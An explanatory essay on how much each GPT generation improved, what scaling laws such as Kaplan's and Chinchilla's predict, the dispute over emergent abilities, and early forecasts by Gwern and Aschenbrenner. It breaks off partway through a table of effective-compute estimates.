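# Early exponential gains in language models and whether such trends continue

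## How much did each GPT generation improve, and on what measure?

GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", is a series of language models made by OpenAI. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-1, announced in June 2018, needed a separate round of training for each task. GPT-4, announced in March 2023, passed a simulated bar exam. Each numbered generation was much larger than the one before, and many researchers and investors came to see the generations as points on a curve that would keep rising.

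A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period. Its graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value, usually by ten (an "order of magnitude"). Whether the GPT series grew exponentially depends on the measure: the resources that went into the models, how accurately they predict text, or their test results.

### The terms

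GPT models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token for that model. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses to turn input into output, and they store what it has learned. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a computer has the model predict each next token in a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it, and the method can use as much text as a company can collect.

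Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In GPT-3, processing one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Brown and colleagues triple that to include the backward pass, which calculates the direction in which to adjust each parameter, giving six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the total is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. This covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, also defines training compute this way.

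The loss is a model's average prediction error on text held out of training, so lower is better. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln *p*. The error is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 3 when *p* is 0.05. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

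Few users want text prediction for its own sake, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Two broader measures came later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs to do the task.

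### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, pretrained GPT-1 on about 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it separately for each kind of test, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or answering school comprehension questions. Fine-tuning is a short second round of training on labelled examples, and every new use needed its own set. GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tests, including some from systems with architectures built for a single task.

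GPT-2 followed eight months later. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, both more than ten times the figures for GPT-1. GPT-2 could write coherent passages of a page or more. Given a suitable prompt, it could also translate, summarise and answer questions at a rudimentary level without fine-tuning. OpenAI reported that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, that technical topics went worse, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires happening under water.

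GPT-3 (May 2020) could continue a pattern from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that this ability, called few-shot learning, was mostly absent in GPT-2. Given such examples, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right. Brown and colleagues also asked people to tell its short news articles from human ones. Readers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% when the articles came from a deliberately bad model.

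GPT-3.5, the model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, powered ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in late 2022. Its ability to hold a conversation and follow instructions was new to most people. One commentator, in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, judged GPT-3.5 good as a proof of concept but little else, whereas Duolingo, Stripe, Morgan Stanley and others built GPT-4 into products. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) places it around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

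| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | New compared with its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | about 10²⁰ (rough calculation) | One pretrained model, adapted to many tasks |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | a few times 10²¹ (implied) | Coherent pages; some tasks without fine-tuning |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | Few-shot learning; three-digit sums |
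| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Conversation, as ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (unconfirmed) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | Image input; high marks on professional exams |

The figures in the table differ considerably in quality. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and compute, citing competition and safety. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and 117 million for GPT-1. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and training time, and labels the result "low-precision".

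Radford and colleagues trained GPT-1 for 100 passes over a corpus they described as about the size of a well-known billion-word collection. Assuming 0.7 words per token and six operations per parameter per token, that makes roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. The GPT-2 figure is also an inference. Epoch AI said the step from 2024's models to a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run would be similar to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which puts GPT-2 at a few times 10²¹ FLOP. These uncertainties don't matter much, because an error of a factor of two is small compared with the 200,000-fold range across the generations.

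### The inputs multiplied

The number of parameters grew about 13-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-2, about 117-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and about 10-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if the unconfirmed figure for GPT-4 is right. Over the same three steps, training compute grew by a factor in the tens, then about 100-fold, then about 67-fold. If growth had been additive, with OpenAI adding as many parameters each generation as it did between GPT-1 and GPT-2, GPT-4 would have had fewer than 5 billion.

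Exponential growth means growth by a constant factor over equal periods, but the GPT generations were unevenly spaced. GPT-2 came eight months after GPT-1, GPT-3 fifteen months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 nearly three years after GPT-3. Compute grew more than fifty-fold a year from GPT-1 to GPT-3, but only about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Plotted by date on a logarithmic chart, the GPT series alone starts to flatten well before GPT-4. Part of the early speed probably reflects a low starting point. Epoch AI found that game-playing programs had already passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and that language models took two more years to catch up.

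A wider sample gives steadier evidence. Jaime Sevilla and his colleagues at Epoch AI compiled the training compute of frontier models (the most advanced of their time) from many developers and estimated that it grew four to five times a year, as he discusses in the podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (AXRP, 2024). The last step in the GPT series fits that rate almost exactly. So "exponential" is a fair description of compute growth for frontier models as a group, but it fits OpenAI's own series less well because the growth rate fell from one generation to the next.

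### The loss crept down

On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text that predates the modern internet, perplexity fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3. Loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02, or about 16%. GPT-3 used roughly a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2.

That ratio is typical. Brown and colleagues trained models over a wide range of sizes and found that loss followed a power law in compute, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by another fixed factor, only slightly below one. The pattern continued, with at most a slight departure, for two orders of magnitude beyond the earlier measurements. Under such a power law, the absolute gain shrinks with every step. The first hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss more than the second does, even though the second requires a hundred times as much additional compute.

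If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and each hundredfold increase cuts the loss by 16%, the loss falls by about 5% a year. A decline at a constant percentage rate is technically exponential, but people don't usually mean a 5% annual decline when they say "exponential progress". The rate also cannot stay constant if the loss has a floor. OpenAI assumed a floor when it forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs, using a formula that includes a term for error that no amount of compute removes.

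Loss is also hard to compare across generations because it depends on the text used to measure it. GPT-1's perplexity of 18.4 can't be compared with GPT-3's higher, nominally worse 20.5, because Radford and colleagues measured GPT-1's per token and on its own corpus of novels. OpenAI published GPT-4's loss only for a collection of its internal code. Only the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 therefore has a clean published comparison of loss.

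Brown and colleagues observed that lower loss went with consistent gains over a broad range of language tasks, so a small change in average prediction error can accompany a large change in what a model does. The size of the improvement also depends partly on the measure, since the same result that lowers loss by 16% lowers perplexity by 43%.

### The test scores depend on the ruler

The GPT-3 launch paper (Brown et al.) predates MMLU, but several older tests cover GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT-3 scores below come from that paper, and the other scores come from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. The prompts varied somewhat in how many worked examples they included, so small gaps between scores mean little.

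| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, challenge set (school science) | 51.6% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 79.3% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 77.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic, F1 score) | 36.5 | 64.1 | 80.9 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | – | 70.0% | 86.4% |

These scores are old, and later models score too close to the maximum on most such tests for the tests to measure further progress. They still show how much the apparent pace of progress depends on the unit, because the same three ARC scores can show it slowing, speeding up or holding nearly steady. In percentage points, the gain was 33.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and 11.1 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a sharp slowdown. Wrong answers fell by a factor of 3.3 and then by a factor of 4, so by that measure progress sped up. The odds of a right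 answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rose 5.4-fold and then 4.5-fold, which is close to steady.

A percentage score can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 100. If a model's underlying ability improves at a constant pace, its score on any single test will follow an S-curve, staying flat while the questions are too hard, rising steeply in the middle, and flattening again near the top. The steep part can look like a sudden leap. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems only about half the time and scored under 10% on every other type of arithmetic problem Brown and colleagues tested. The full model, 13 times larger, scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition and about 25% on four-digit addition. But the average score of GPT-3 models across 42 benchmarks rose smoothly with model size.

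The size of the gain on the bar exam, probably the best-known result of the series, also depends on the scale used. GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298, a rise of 40%. Because most human candidates score between those two marks, this moved the model from about the 10th percentile to about the 90th. In the same OpenAI report, however, the two models got identical marks in English literature and in the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination, and both stayed below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. OpenAI also had people compare the two models' answers to ordinary user prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and they preferred GPT-4's on 70% of prompts.

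The tests used to measure progress also change from one generation to the next. Epoch AI compared the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with that from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but could not use the same tests for both because models had come close to full marks on most benchmarks where GPT-3 scored at all. It instead used tests that were prominent in each period and hard for the older model in each pair. The large gains it found are real, but this selection favours large gains because a test on which the older model already did well cannot show one.

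METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take humans, avoids part of this problem because it has no ceiling. Epoch AI reports that it rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Given the release dates, it doubled about every six and a half months or slightly less in both steps, which is consistent with exponential growth. The choice of unit also partly explains this pattern. Tasks can take humans anywhere from seconds to years, so progress on this scale naturally comes in multiples, and a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard.

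The ECI has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to use its scores to call one model 20% more capable than another. Steady progress on the index appears as a straight line on a linear scale. The choice of unit doesn't affect how models rank. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, while the median leader since then has held first place for about seven weeks.

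### Three claims that often pass as one

"AI progress is exponential" can mean that the inputs grew exponentially. This is well supported for the training compute of frontier models. The estimates for individual models are rough, but the growth is so large that the conclusion still holds.

"Exponential gains" can also mean that capability grew exponentially. The evidence supports this if capability is measured in hours of human work, but it is unclear for most other units, and a percentage of questions answered can't keep growing exponentially because it stops at 100. Growth in inputs doesn't settle the question, because better methods also raise capability. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade before its study to increases in scale, which leaves a third for everything else. Sevilla told AXRP that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained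 an equivalent of GPT-2 for about $700, compared with an estimated $100,000 for the original in 2019. A chart of spending alone would show a drop of more than 99% between these two equally capable models.

The remaining claim, that the growth will continue, is a forecast that people began making early. In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI hypothesized that performance would improve further with more compute and data. At the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), several participants were optimistic that the trend would hold for models much larger than GPT-3. These expectations about capability held up well, at least up to GPT-4.

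Parameter counts, the input people quoted most often, did not keep growing. Erdil calculated that if they had continued to grow as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. The leading models at that time were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4. He estimated that GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, had 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. Meta's Llama 3.3, whose size is public, had 70 billion and outscored the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

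## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

The small, regular fall in loss between GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not surprise OpenAI. A few months before GPT-3 appeared, the company's researchers had measured how loss changes with scale in smaller models and found simple curves that could be extended to larger ones. Such a curve is called a scaling law. It is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size, the amount of text it is trained on or its training compute. Scaling laws are the strongest quantitative argument that larger models will be better than smaller ones, but they forecast only prediction error and have no terms for exam results, products or dates.

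### Loss falls slowly and steadily

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that convert tokens into numbers. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked in well-received Reddit posts. They also varied the models' shape, from deep and narrow to shallow and wide, but at a given number of parameters, loss differed by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes.

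Scale mattered much more. With enough text, a well-chosen model size and efficient training settings, loss followed a power law in compute across eight orders of magnitude:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the token vocabulary. Because the exponent is small, large increases in compute reduce the loss only slightly. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

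If a model starts with a loss of 3.00, three successive tenfold increases in compute reduce it to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12, so the reductions shrink from 0.33 to 0.26. For the roughly hundredfold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the law predicts a 21% reduction in loss, while the measured reduction on Penn Treebank was 16%. The comparison is rough because GPT-2's compute is inferred and Penn Treebank is a different kind of text from the web pages used to derive the law.

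The law can't hold forever. A power law keeps falling towards zero, but loss has a floor above zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues used their own equations to estimate where the law would break down. They put most of any extra compute into larger models and let the amount of text grow slowly. Loss also follows a power law in the amount of text, and at some point the compute law gives a lower loss than that much text allows. The two curves cross at about 10²⁴ FLOP, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, although the researchers warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

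GPT-3 used about a third of that compute, and GPT-4 used more than twenty times that compute, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. That would put GPT-4 above the upper end of the range. But by then, researchers at DeepMind had found a better way to train models.

### More text and smaller models

Under the 2020 equations, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Several developers did roughly that. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

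In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each would grow to about 3.2 times its previous size. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that model size should grow faster than text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally shrinks during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. A model measured partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so measurements taken partway through understated what a model could learn from less text.

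To test the new recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one large model, Chinchilla. It used about the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. It also beat the 63.4% that a group of 73 competitive forecasters had expected from the best model of June 2023, more than a year before that date.

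Their formula for the loss has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by its limited training text. If N or D stays fixed, its term stays the same however much the other grows.

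The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the text penalty by about 13% at typical data sizes. Taken at face value, the original fit recommended about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected one recommends about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla and that their two other methods supported. So the practical advice survived, with new constants:

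L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.081 and the text penalty is 0.075, so the predicted loss is 1.974. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the penalties are 0.050 and 0.132, and the predicted loss is 2.000. Gopher's larger size lowers its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller amount of text raises it by 0.057. Chinchilla's predicted loss is therefore just over 1% lower, and it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

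The same formula shows what happens when a developer scales Chinchilla up by the recommended recipe.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

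The first hundredfold increase cuts the loss by 4.4% and the next by 2.0%, whereas the 2020 law would have given 21% both times. But each increase removes 56% of the remaining loss above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that a small reduction in that distance could come with a large improvement in quality.

Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. The standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues give for E is 0.03, as large as the distance left in the last row of the table. Chinchilla is 0.23 above the floor with the unrounded original constants and 0.16 above it with the corrected ones, so a better fit to part of the same data removed almost a third of the apparent room for improvement. The last row also extrapolates far beyond any model in the fit.

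These constants apply only to a particular way of training. When Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network, they matched the team's main models on tokens early in a passage but did worse on later ones. A new design or cleaner text can put a developer on a lower loss curve, which the law for the old method does not predict. The formulas also cover only pretraining. This mattered little for GPT-4, since OpenAI found that the model did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before training on human feedback as after it. It matters more for reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning.

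### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Predicting a model's loss before its training finishes is a harder test of a scaling law than fitting finished models, because no one can choose the curve after seeing the result. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It used no partial results from the run. The prediction came from a power law with a minimum loss, fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. By available estimates, that limit is about the compute used to train GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

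OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, which is closer to measuring a skill. It based the forecast on models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law, and OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

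These are impressive results over a very long extrapolation, but OpenAI selected the problems. It left out the 15 hardest and kept only those that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given enough attempts. This restriction is practical, because very low pass rates are hard to measure, but it excludes any ability that the small models lack altogether. OpenAI also withheld the compute figures, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast.

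OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. On one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the trend from earlier models would have given the wrong direction.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that a smooth decline in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in what models can do. They compared it to economic growth, since you can't tell from an economy's growth which particular inventions were behind it.

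*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper places GPT-3's jump in arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and a similar jump in Google's LaMDA models at about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, and models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

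GPT-3 performed at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at full size. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance with a similar design and about eight times GPT-3's compute. More scale was enough to overcome what had looked like a limit of the method.

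Wei and colleagues note that better text or training can lower the thresholds, so they are not fixed for each task. In one study, extra training on instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. Many of the tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. An addition that is off by one digit therefore scores the same as one that is off by a billion, as Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) explains. According to a summary by the ReFORM Reading Group (2026), the underlying improvement is in the probability of getting each token right.

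When every token of an answer must be correct, steady gains in accuracy per token can leave the score near zero at first and then raise it sharply. For a ten-token answer with independent errors, a model that gets each token right half the time gives a fully correct answer 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token the figure is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, at 95% it is 60% and at 99% it is 90%. Schaeffer and his colleagues also produced apparent leaps on purpose by applying similarly strict metrics to vision models, for which nobody had claimed emergence.

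This probably accounts for much of the jump in arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that loss was already improving in models that still scored near chance. They doubted that the scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single choice.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) addresses that objection. On multiple-choice questions, a model can score better on a smoother metric by shifting its probabilities among the options in the same way for every question, while still being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. The jumps remained with metrics that do measure whether a model can tell them apart. The paper ties the jumps to pretraining loss instead of model size, calling an ability emergent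 if models above a certain loss lack it and models below that loss have it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute, adds that whether a metric reflects mastery of the task matters more than whether it is continuous. It also quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to a mixture of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the erratic scores on multiple-choice tests to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.2. It answers correctly if the most likely wrong option has a probability of 0.1, but incorrectly if that option has 0.3. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change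 with scale, as well as the probability of the right one.

The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good case that many jumps in ability follow from smooth underlying improvement, and OpenAI used a similar principle to forecast coding skill from the tiny pass rates of small models. But users need the whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong token in twenty usually doesn't run, so users see a real change when a model starts writing programs that do, and a smooth loss curve alone can't predict when that will happen.

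### A bend that earlier data cannot show

Ordinary power laws have a further weakness: on a plain, non-logarithmic chart they can only flatten gradually. They can't stay flat and then drop, or get worse before they get better, and real models sometimes do both. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws together. With a single join, or break, it is

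y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the error and x is the scale, for example in compute. The constant a is the floor on the error, and b and c₀ describe the first power law. The break comes at scale d, c₁ is the change of slope there, and f sets how gradual the change is. The formula gave the best extrapolation on 75% of the language tasks in the paper's comparison, while no other formula did so on more than 10%.

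The last factor in the formula also shows how little warning a break may give. For a sharp break, with f = 0.1 and c₁ = 1, the factor lowers the reducible error by only 0.01% at half the scale of the break, but by 90% at ten times that scale. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between otherwise identical training runs at roughly 0.02 in loss, or somewhat less than 1%, so the early change would be too small to detect. A gradual break is easier to notice because, with f = 1, the error is already 9% below the earlier trend at a tenth of the scale of the break. Breaks can also slow improvement, and a sharp one would be just as hard to detect in advance.

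This difficulty remains despite Caballero and colleagues' success. With enough breaks, their formula can fit any smooth curve, as they acknowledge, so only its extrapolations count as evidence. Most of their plots cover the region around a single break, which they had fitted to the smaller models' results. This is easier than forecasting a break that those results show no sign of.

Later work has mostly made forecasters more cautious. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that a flat stretch may mean that a curve has levelled off or that its steep part is still ahead. It criticises the usual practice of fitting a single best curve because this hides the second possibility. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can substantially change a paper's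 conclusions, and that many papers don't report enough detail for others to check those conclusions.

Even for loss, a formula's close fit to existing data is a poor guide to its accuracy far beyond that data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula that combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws. On one full data set, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation, but its error on far extrapolations was three times its error inside the fitted range. In its basic form, the new formula roughly halved the error inside the range but barely reduced it far outside (from 2.46 to 2.32 on the paper's scale). It did much better when fitted to a sparser selection of the data, so the choice of formula can matter. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a hint of the same problem when their curve of the lowest loss for each amount of compute bent slightly and projections from their smallest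 models disagreed with those from their largest.

### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

People use "diminishing returns" for two different findings. In the ordinary sense, each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before. Kaplan and colleagues stated this in 2020, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as a basic property of the laws, with each doubling of a model's size or data lowering the loss by only a few percent. The formula predicts that using a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by 4.4%.

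A final loss clearly higher than the forecast from smaller runs with the same method and the same kind of text would be news. Establishing that requires the forecast, the compute and the final loss. For GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the forecast and the final loss matched on one collection of code, but it withheld the compute. When some large training runs disappointed in 2024 and 2025, users who saw only the finished product could not tell which kind of diminishing returns was to blame. The loss might also have matched the forecast exactly while the abilities people wanted failed to appear, since no established law connects loss to those abilities.

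If a model's loss is confirmed to be higher than predicted, the cause still has to be found. The developer might have tuned the run badly, or run short of fresh text and repeated the same pages, which the Chinchilla experiments did not test. Engineers can correct bad tuning, and better data may solve the text shortage. A slowdown in the scaling trend itself would be more serious, because every later increase in compute would lower loss by less than the old law predicted.

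## Who expected the early curve to continue, and what did investors stake on it?

The scaling laws alone did not justify expecting GPT-4's successors to improve as much as GPT-4 had. A few writers published quantitative arguments that they would, and others explained early on why they doubted those arguments. Meanwhile, companies committed hundreds of billions of dollars, for reasons that only partly overlapped with the arguments for continued improvement.

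### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 attracted little attention when OpenAI announced it. The independent essayist Gwern was one of the first people to treat it as a turning point, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters and thought gains might be tapering off by that size. GPT-3 was well above that size, and its loss still followed the trend line. Training it had cost an estimated $5 million, and he thought $10 million to $100 million would pay for models with trillions of parameters.

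Gwern claimed, in what he called the strong scaling hypothesis, that researchers who have a network design that works at any size can simply train ever larger versions of it, and that more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict so much varied data. To explain why predicting text should lead to intelligence, he traced a model's loss, in bits per character, through its training. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5, learning words and punctuation to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together to a little under 3. At about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 a sample can pass as human for a few sentences. People doing the same task need about 0.7.

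Most of the difference between a fluent model and a person therefore lies in a small remaining error. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random makes mistakes that any reader would notice, yet correcting all of them would lower the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that a dead character is dead would lower it by far less. On this view, the last small reductions in loss depend on understanding causality and common sense, and a model can't achieve them without learning to reason.

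Gwern had never found this convincing on its own. He wrote that the necessary text might not exist, that a model might use all its capacity to memorise facts, or that the design might be wrong for abstract thought. GPT-3 persuaded him because it had worked in practice. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and calculated that another thousandfold increase in compute would bring it to 1.24. Since halving the loss had added so many abilities, he asked what a further cut of about 30% would add. He said he didn't know and knew of nobody who did.

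The halving comes from a mistake in units. Gwern used a base-2 logarithm for GPT-2, but his figure for GPT-3 comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. With natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss is 2.30 and the drop to GPT-3 is about 25%. His question still applies after the correction, because another thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did. GPT-4 used only about 67 times GPT-3's compute, which would cut the loss by 18% under the same formula.

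The essay also explains why OpenAI in particular made this bet. In Gwern's account, DeepMind believed it still had to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and Google's money let it take its time. OpenAI, which had no such patron, set up a for-profit subsidiary to take investment, which it staked on scale. OpenAI had little to lose if scaling failed, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

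Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern reported that "the curves have not bent". He expected training runs costing $10 million to become an ordinary business expense, and parameter counts to stop rising because the Chinchilla results had shown that the largest models needed more text, not more parameters. He listed risks, including a drop in venture capital and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and he allowed that scaling might finally disappoint over the next two years. In a later note, he said his most important wrong prediction was that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT then panicked them into doing so.

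### Aschenbrenner adds up the orders of magnitude

The most detailed extrapolation was *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside it, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. AGI has no agreed definition, but Aschenbrenner meant a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. In his opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

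He added up the orders of magnitude gained from more compute and from better algorithms, and called the combined quantity effective compute. An algorithm that reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute counts as a tenfold gain. He worked out how much effective compute had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and projected its growth from GPT-4 to the end of 2027.

| Source of improvement (in orders of magnitude) | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | After GPT-4, to the end of 2027 |
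|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
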